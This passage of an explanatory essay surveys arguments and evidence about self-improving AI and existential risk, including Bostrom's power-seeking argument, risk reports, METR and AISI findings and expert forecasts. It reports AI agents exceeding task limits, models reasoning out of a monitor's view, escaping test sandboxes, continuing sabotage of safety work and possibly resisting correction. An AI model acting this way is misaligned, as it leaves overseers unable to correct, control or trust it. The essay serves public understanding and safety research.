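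This fits the TasteVal results, in which the best model chose experiments well once someone else had defined the problem. It is good evidence that AI could not yet replace the inventor in mid-2026, but it doesn't show how long that will last. The comparison with a microphone is less persuasive, because it suits a model that grades its own essays but not research whose results a program can check. AI companies also keep adding new data, chips and users. The "self" that improves is therefore a company together with its models, and a model can speed up that improvement without being able to do all of the work.

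Evans and colleagues also reject the picture of one mind raising itself to godlike intelligence, which they call "almost certainly wrong." They expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people and AI agents working together. Part of their evidence is that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, when working on hard problems, write out what amounts to a debate between several viewpoints that question and check one another. The researchers prompted and amplified these debates and found that the debates help explain the models' accuracy. Other models began to reason this way when training rewarded them only for correct answers.

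They conclude that safety depends more on institutions than on correcting one model at a time. Courts work because judges and lawyers have defined roles, whoever fills them, and AI agents could have such roles too. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination.

An intelligence explosion could still happen if it came from many AI agents rather than a single mind. The growth models already assume millions of AI researchers, and many agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. A society of agents also wouldn't guarantee people a place in it, although Evans and colleagues insist that people remain in the loop. One of their examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. People could likewise do useful jobs in AI research without any of them understanding or controlling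 the whole system.

### What would make AI a foundational threat

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. A foundational threat is an existential risk that comes from what a technology is and does by itself, not only from how people use it. Nuclear weapons endanger a large part of humanity, but mainly because someone might launch them. A nuclear reactor can melt down against everyone's wishes, but a meltdown would not end civilisation. If a dictator used obedient AI to seize power permanently, that would be an existential catastrophe, but it would come from the dictator's choices.

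AI would be a foundational threat if a system could pursue aims nobody intended and defeat people's attempts to stop it, and if people had no later chance to correct the outcome. Building its own successor is not one of these conditions, but it could make all three more likely. Capability would rise faster, and Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less of the research lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems.

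A new kind of technology is therefore not necessarily dangerous. Suppose AI took over all the work of making small translation models cheaper to train, with each system designing the next. It would be the first technology to replace its own inventor, but it would not threaten anyone's survival. A virus invents nothing and has no aims, yet it can kill millions of people because it copies itself and spreads. Novelty also doesn't determine what governments should do. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answer a critic who argues that AI's unplanned abilities make it fundamentally different and justify restrictions on what companies release. They reply that such restrictions have serious drawbacks and that society can become more resilient without them.

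Novelty weakens one common reason for optimism, that people have learned to live with every powerful technology so far. People had to choose each improvement to those technologies, so they could stop, or at least wait, when something went wrong. That history is much less reassuring about a technology that can improve without people choosing each change.

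## From self-improving AI to a threat to humanity

Even if AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates, something still has to go wrong before humanity is in danger. Chan and colleagues describe three ways that could happen. People could lose control of the AI systems, dangerous technologies could arrive faster than society can defend against them, or one company, state or group could gain so much power that nobody can check it.

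### Losing control of the successors

Loss of control would go roughly like this:

1. AI does more and more of the research, and people do less.
2. People understand less of what goes on in the research, so they miss more mistakes.
3. A system with a flaw in its aims helps to build the next system and passes the flaw on.
4. A later system is capable enough to act against people's wishes, and does.
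5. People can't stop it or undo what it has done.

The first step is well under way, and Anthropic's code review backlog is an early sign of the second. Anthropic quotes one employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. A model could also pass on its bad habits by accident when it writes training data for its successor or grades the successor's answers. Anthropic thinks the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. It also describes a better outcome, in which the models are aligned well enough to solve problems that people have not solved, or wise enough to halt development if they can't solve them.

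Which of these happens depends on a threshold much like the one for r. As an invented example, suppose 1% of a model's actions go against its developers' intentions, and each generation would have 1.5 times as many such actions as the last if nobody intervened. If testing and training remove half of them, each generation has 0.75 times as many as the last, and the rate falls to 0.03% after 12 generations. If they remove only a fifth, each generation has 1.2 times as many as the last, and the rate rises to about 9% after 12 generations. Anthropic concedes that people may not manage to build the tools they would need to tell whether the real rate is rising or falling.

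Even a system that misbehaves 9% of the time might just be erratic, with no aim of its own. Erratic behavior could do a lot of damage, but it would not lead the system to resist correction. The last two steps require a system to have an aim that people would object to, and to pursue it consistently enough to plan for it. This is the weakest part of the chain, because there is little evidence so far of a flaw growing into such an aim over several generations of models.

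### Why a capable AI might resist correction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for expecting such aims in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke a version of it into separate premises so readers can see which one they doubt. The most pessimistic version is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The arguments differ in detail, but all three depend on AI systems being very capable, having aims nobody intended, having reasons to resist correction, and leaving people no second chance.

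In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, argue that nothing stops AI at the human level. Their example is the board game Go, at which AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike taking over the world. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) says that today's agents are far more capable than they are reliable, which for now protects people against a sudden takeover. That seems right, since a takeover would presumably require many successful steps in a row, and an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 50 in a row only 8% of the time. But Skorburg doesn't expect the gap to last, and AI companies have good reason to close it because their customers want reliable agents.

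The premise about aims rests on Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a smarter system does not automatically have better aims. Developers also can't write aims directly into a neural network. They reward behaviour, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour. A model whose aim is honesty and a model whose aim is its grader's approval will give the same answers as long as the grader can spot every lie. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food. People later invented sweeteners that satisfy that taste with no calories.

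The best objection is that today's models mostly behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, called most current models "pretty well aligned" and would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person. But Hubinger was very worried about future models. A common reason for such worry is that people can still understand and check most of what today's models do, but will find this much harder once models surpass them.

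AI that behaves well almost all the time may also be dangerous. RohanS (2026) asks in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* whether the danger comes mainly from systems that consistently have large unintended goals or from systems that very rarely do. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies there that consistently misaligned systems account for most of the danger, but that rare failures make such systems more likely. Kokotajlo asks whether people held as slaves would also nearly always do what was intended. Presumably many would, which is a good reason not to infer a system's aims from its obedience. Rare failures also add up. If 20 million AI researchers each do one task a day and one task in a million goes badly wrong, there will be 20 such failures a day.

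Bostrom expects resistance because some things are useful for almost any goal. A system whose goal is to prove theorems will prove more of them if it keeps running, has more computers and prevents anyone from changing that goal. This applies best to systems whose goals concern results far in the future. A model whose only goal is to finish today's task by permitted means has little to gain from resisting, and companies can try to train models to be like that. But they also want agents that finish long projects despite obstacles, and a safety restriction is an obstacle. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents being tested took actions their operators had not intended. Such incidents are evidence that agents can exceed the limits of their tasks,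 but much weaker evidence that they have lasting aims to protect.

The last premise is that people get no second chance. If a superintelligent system has taken control, nobody can go back and fix its training. The methods for controlling it must therefore work the first time, on a system more capable than any they have been tried on. Bostrom adds that a system might behave well while it is weak and stop once it is strong enough to take control. Ord thinks self-improvement would make the problem worse, because bigger jumps between models would leave people no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful ones do.

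Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, object that people are getting plenty of warning. The misbehaviour of 2026 became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reaction was fierce. They also reject the assumption that an AI system outside human control is automatically a catastrophe. They think people should identify the specific harms such a system could cause, above all through cyberattacks, and defend against each.

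I. J. Good's successors have most trouble with this objection, because their argument doesn't rule out a long series of small failures that people learn from. But such warnings help only if companies act on them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. The incidents that become public are the ones agents failed to hide, so clumsy agents will always be overrepresented. A list of specific defences also works less well against an opponent that can look for gaps in it.

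Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. If six premises each had an 80% chance, the chance that all six hold would be only 26%. Someone can therefore find every premise likely and still think the catastrophe probably won't happen, although even a much smaller chance would be alarming.

### What reviewers concluded about today's models

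Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains one of the most detailed attempts to show that existing models are not about to do any of this. Anthropic treats misalignment more formally than it treats the risks from automated research or from chemical and biological weapons, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out. It argues that:

- its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly;
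- the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm;
- severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely;
- if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The last claim is weakly worded, so most of the reassurance has to come from the others. Anthropic itself lists ways they could fail. Models might be better at acting covertly or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

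METR staff reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

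Their review was fairly light, as they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much better access for its separate review of the section on automated research, and it also agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also found a low risk for much weaker models, again partly because they were not capable enough. Limited capability is a good reason to feel safe today, but not during an intelligence explosion, which would remove the limit. The safety margin that limited capability provides has also shrunk. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found it plausible that agents inside AI companies had the ability and motive to operate for a short time without people knowing.

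Alignment training seems to be improving in some respects. Hubinger views current models favourably, and the auditor in TasteVal found no cheating in the newest models' final submissions. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether a better score means a better-aligned model or one that has learned to do well on the tests.

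### Models are getting harder to oversee

People can monitor what a model does even if they can't be sure of its aims. Companies usually have a second AI system read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while working, and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls the degree to which this is possible a system's "monitorability". Written reasoning is especially useful because it can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, but only if the model needs to write its plans down and does so honestly.

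In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that both conditions were weakening. The institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts.

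The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes. Recent models got past a monitor that was shown only their actions more often than older ones did, though the most capable of them usually refused to try, and the monitor caught nearly all the complicated escapes. The full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

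Monitoring used to reveal most of a model's thinking and now reveals less, and AISI says that other methods can't yet fully replace written reasoning. Reasoning without writing out the steps doesn't mean that a model is hiding anything.

Self-improvement could make this worse. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI's Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better pre-training and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training data produced by other models can give a model more control over what it writes. They say their measures of monitorability are imperfect, but expect oversight through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent. AI systems doing AI research would be working on better pre-training, new designs and more training data from models, so self-improvement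 will probably erode monitorability unless somebody makes it a goal.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful. They think extra money for controlling agents would do more good than extra money for alignment, and they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with capabilities if companies and governments invest in it. They say known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, so they may be right about the agents of 2026. But much of control depends on monitoring, so AISI's results are especially bad news for their approach.

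### Defences that take longer than attacks

AI could contribute to a disaster even if people kept control of every system. In this case the steps are:

1. AI makes it much quicker to develop something dangerous, such as a new virus.
2. Somebody makes it and releases it, on purpose or by accident.
3. The defence arrives too late, because it depends on factories, clinics or laws.
4. The damage is so great that humanity never recovers.

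Chan and colleagues use viruses and vaccines to explain the third step. AI could speed up the design of both. After that, a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and inject it into one person at a time. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, so even instant design by an AI would have saved only a few days out of eleven months.

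If cases of the virus double every five days, a delay of 100 days allows 20 doublings, enough for one case to become a million. People would avoid each other long before that, which would slow the spread. But a faster design would still help little if everything after it took as long as before, because the virus would keep spreading in the meantime.

Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to be more evenly matched in computer security, where both are mostly digital. But after Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software in its first weeks of use, Anthropic reports that the bottleneck for defenders became fixing them quickly enough. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a hospital has to install the fix without breaking its own systems.

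The same physical delays also slow attackers. Building a new weapon requires materials, equipment and experiments, and better software doesn't make cells grow faster. An intelligence explosion confined to mathematics and programming would therefore leave society more time to prepare for dangers like these.

The last step, from disaster to existential catastrophe, is the weakest. Societies have survived terrible plagues and wars, and a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people is not an existential catastrophe in the strict sense. A rapid series of disasters might be harder to survive than any one of them, because each would damage the hospitals, factories and governments needed to deal with the next. People can also do a lot to reduce the danger in advance, for example by stockpiling protective equipment or keeping the most dangerous abilities out of publicly available models.

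### One group with decisive power

An intelligence explosion could also end badly because AI does exactly what it is told:

1. One company or state gets slightly ahead in automated AI research.
2. Accelerating progress turns the small lead into a large one.
3. The leader turns its better AI into military, political or economic power.
4. Rivals, courts and its own officials can no longer stop it.
5. It keeps that power permanently.

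The second step is that faster progress could widen the gap between the leading models and the rest. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed models. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the delay stays the same, that gap will equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. Ord expects the wider gap to encourage a winner-takes-all contest. But the delay might shrink, because rivals can steal a model, hire away researchers or work out a method once they know it exists. Chan and colleagues accept that this spread could help preserve checks on power.

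The third step is the weakest, at least between countries. A state with much better AI doesn't automatically have more ships or missiles, and a rival with nuclear weapons can still threaten to use them. A sudden advantage is more likely in cyberspace, since the attacks themselves are software. Chan and colleagues worry that a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead there into a decisive one.

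Someone would need much less new technology to seize power within a country. A president or company head with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade or outmanoeuvre the few people whose agreement matters. In the longer run, automating the army and civil service removes many of the people who could refuse an illegal order. Better alignment doesn't help here and may hurt, because a perfectly obedient system is more useful to a dictator than one that sometimes disobeys. The risk depends largely on whom the systems obey and whether they will refuse to break the law.

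Fear of this outcome is also dangerous. A government that expects a rival to gain a permanent advantage has a reason to attack before that happens. It might attack even if r is well below 1 and the rival's self-improvement would have faded within months.

### How far the danger depends on speed

Speed makes all three outcomes more likely, mainly because people and institutions don't speed up along with the AI. According to Ord, self-improvement would probably accelerate the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it, such as safety research, careful decisions inside the company, and society's efforts to understand what is happening.

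If that is the problem, the gap between AI development and safety work matters more than the pace of development. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away at today's pace, and the safety work needed to control it would take six years.

| Pace compared with today | Dangerous AI arrives after | Safety work is ready after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unchanged | 10 years | 6 years | 4 years early |
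| Both 10 times as fast | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months early |
| AI 10 times as fast, safety 3 times | 12 months | 24 months | A year late |
| AI unchanged, safety at half its pace | 10 years | 12 years | 2 years late |

The speed of AI progress alone therefore doesn't determine whether it turns out well or badly. AI can already help with safety research. Anthropic's Claude agents outperformed two human researchers on the problem of how a weak model can supervise a strong one. Safety researchers could also use the same millions of AI workers as everyone else, if companies give them the compute.

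But some of the safety work is hard to speed up. If one of the six years is spent passing laws and observing how systems behave in use, doing the other five years of work ten times faster still leaves 18 months, and the safety work is finished six months too late.

People would also have to trust the AI systems that do the research. AISI has tested whether Claude models would undermine safety work. Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to share the problem. The institute warns that even good results aren't conclusive, because models may behave differently when they detect a test. Bad safety research can also be hard to spot, since a method meant to remove deception might only teach a model to hide it better.

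Slow progress has dangers even without an intelligence explosion. Skorburg expects that making AI reliable will mostly mean rebuilding human work around it, and worries about this more than about an AI rebellion. A bank or a ministry might hand over one task at a time, each for a sensible reason. The employees who knew how to do the work would retire, and other organisations would come to depend on the new system. After 30 years, people might still have the legal right to take back control but no longer know how to run anything without the AI. A slower pace gives voters and courts time to object, but competition gives each organisation a reason to continue.

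Slowing AI development also doesn't help much by itself if the risk comes with each new system rather than with each year. If every generation of AI has a 2% chance of a serious flaw that nobody notices, 30 generations have a 45% chance of at least one, whether they take three years or thirty. The extra time helps if people use it to develop better tests. Tests that halved the chance per generation would reduce the total to 26%.

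## How expert opinion divides on the dates and the danger

Experts disagree by decades about when AI will outperform people, and their estimates of the danger range from well under 1% to about 50%. Part of this is real disagreement about the four premises. The rest comes from people answering different questions at different times, often using the same name for different events.

### When AI will outperform professionals

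The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for roughly human-level AI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

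According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert saw an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, and experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Without that assumption, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). But the same answers imply a chance of about one in five by 2039, so a typical expert on the panel doesn't regard early dates as absurd.

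The wording may also have made the dates a little later. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and such agreement could come years after the system does. Doing every office job is also a much higher bar than doing AI research. Still, an intelligence explosion around 2030 would probably lead to AI that can do every office job soon afterwards. Someone whose central date is 2050 must therefore doubt at least one of the first three premises, though the survey doesn't show which.

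An older and larger survey shows how much the wording of a question can matter. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should have been close.

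| Who answered | When | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals | 2047, if before 2100 |

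The 69-year difference between the first two rows is larger than most disagreements between experts. Perhaps people who read "occupation" think of everything a nurse or a judge does, while people who read "task" think of something short and well defined.

People who build AI expect it to advance much faster than the public does. In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and a sample of American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks as well as a skilled professional. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff and 5% of American workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

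The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The groups differed mainly in how fast they thought AI would improve.

A Korean summary, 박정환's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. The 1,334 staff came from every department, so many of them don't do AI research. The 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel. The analysis left out the 12% to 21% of them who answered "don't know" on each question, which makes the public look surer than it is. When pollsters repeated the survey in September, the share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%, the largest change on any question. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November is arguably a discovery of that level, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize.

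### Whether AI research would run away

Very few surveys ask directly about an intelligence explosion, but one by AI Impacts did in 2023. It described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. Slightly more than half of the researchers who answered thought this argument was at least about as likely to be right as wrong, and the rest considered it unlikely. Many AI researchers therefore already considered an intelligence explosion plausible when AI did almost none of their work.

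The Forecasting Research Institute designed a survey about this feedback loop in late 2025, but mostly asked about developments that would accompany it, such as benchmark scores, hiring and data centres. In the resulting report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee at the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. That is hard to reconcile with millions of AI researchers replacing a few thousand people by then, because a company that no longer needed most of its staff should be worth vastly more per employee.

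The most detailed evidence on what researchers think comes from interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the other five came from nonprofits and the rest of industry.

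The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without people. They did not publish how many participants expected one. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, most often citing a shortage of compute. At least 11 participants must therefore have expressed both the worry and the doubts, which is consistent because a risk can be serious without being likely.

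Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student argued that language models could not come up with an idea that changes the whole field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. But the division was not complete. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a company researcher thought the change would be gradual and visible, with no single day when self-improvement suddenly starts working.

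Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said that they had seen how fast the models improved and how often earlier objections had failed. Sceptics replied that AI companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need investors. Academics have a reputational reason to be cautious, and one said that anyone who raises such ideas at a university may be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at an AI company, so working there may not be what convinced them.

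The interviews are much better evidence about why researchers disagree than about how many are on each side. Twenty-five participants are too few to show what the field as a whole believes, especially since ten came through personal contacts and referrals. Field and colleagues also used Claude to sort participants' positions for some comparisons between groups.

### How likely a catastrophe is

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds, mostly without success. At the end, the median AI expert's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the median superforecaster's.

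| Who answered | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% |
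| AI experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a median 5% chance of disaster from AI advances in general, and 10% from people being unable to control advanced AI. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each version of the question, and the mention of losing control probably made a disaster easier to imagine.

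The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in its rapid scenario, AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical work. Experts who imagined the rapid scenario gave a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

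These figures don't suggest that experts on forecasting panels became more worried after 2022, even though AI improved far more than they had expected. But the two groups of experts differ, and the tournament recruited partly among people already concerned about existential risk. The 2026 question also leaves out much of what worries people about AI, such as a system taking permanent control without killing a tenth of humanity.

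"Catastrophe" can mean something much smaller still. A panel of 272 experts from 37 countries judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also severe damage to democracy or privacy, or losses of more than $100 billion, which a single very destructive hurricane can cause. The University of Queensland (2026), whose staff helped to run the study, says the experts answered anonymously in three rounds to limit the influence of individual interests. This is a sensible precaution, but answers about large financial losses are not evidence about extinction.

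### Public warnings

Many prominent researchers have signed statements that give no probability. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a stronger statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The heads of the three companies did not sign it.

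Most of the public seems to have missed these debates until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, published a warning about the race to build ever more powerful AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss a 10%, 20% or higher chance of catastrophe.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a more specific warning. He had helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, and had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. He began a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover in *Driverless*. AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people who want to stop them are as powerless as one person trying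 to stop the American military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in such a takeover, but his definition doesn't require any deaths.

Christiano, an OpenAI board member, has since estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 10% in the coming year (Constantin, 2026) and near 50% within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026). Together, the two figures imply that the danger grows quickly. After a 10% risk in the first year, the risk would have to be about 25% in each of the next two for the total to reach 50%.

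Christiano also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, without a slowdown, there was a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). So when he says a takeover could become possible within months, he means that there is a serious chance of it, but that it will probably take longer. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

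Hinton said on stage that superintelligence was closer than he had expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control, Shivaune Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026). Two years earlier, he had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%.

Later that month, the METR researcher Nikola Jurkovic published a letter to his family. Without "a substantial deliberate slowdown", he wrote, there was about an even chance that AI would destroy or disempower humanity by the end of 2030. According to *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026), Jurkovic also saw a 5% to 20% chance that people would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. The month before, he had co-written METR's review of Anthropic's risk report. The review's finding that the risk was low is compatible with his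 forecast, because it rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, which are growing quickly.

Chan and colleagues are more cautious. The 22 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto), and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They say AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They regard an intelligence explosion as possible but uncertain, and give no probability for it or for a loss of control. They think AI's productivity gains are still too small to start one, but are probably getting close. Hinton and Christiano give much stronger warnings, but Hinton's co-authors don't necessarily share his level of alarm.

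### Sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. In 2024, he called the idea that AI threatens human existence "complete B.S." He expects people to build goals and safety limits into future systems, as engineers build safety into jet engines. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on his alternative to language models.

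The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models but not his confidence about safety. In 2025, he still argued that making these models larger would not produce AGI, because they make too many basic mistakes and need to be combined with systems that reason by explicit rules. He has called for much stricter regulation, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking companies to pause training more powerful models.

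The results of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can't do original intellectual work. They are weaker evidence against Marcus's point about combining methods, since AI's recent mathematical results rely partly on programs that check proofs by fixed rules. They don't refute LeCun's point about the physical world either. But an AI system could do AI research without understanding how to load a dishwasher, so his objection applies much more to human-level AI than to premise 1.

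Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, object mainly to the later steps. They still expect institutions to slow AI's effects and people to keep AI under control, though by 2026 they had become more cautious about both predictions.

In *Nvidia CEO Promises Not to Kill Everybody Before 2030*, Tangermann (2026) reports that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has also asked for a more rational and grounded discussion of AI's dangers. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies buy, so it would lose a great deal from a slowdown.

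### Why the estimates are so far apart

People often call their estimate of the danger their "p(doom)", but according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. Jurkovic's 50% estimate covers disempowerment as well as death, so it is broader than an estimate of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. It also assumes no slowdown, a condition missing from the Deccan Chronicle's headline, *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). If Jurkovic thought there was a 40% chance of a slowdown that removed most of the danger, his overall estimate would be nearer 30%.

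Differences in definition don't fully explain the gap between the estimates. The median expert on the forecasting panel gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, even in the rapid scenario. That is compatible with Jurkovic's 50% only if nearly all of his figure consists of takeovers in which most people survive.

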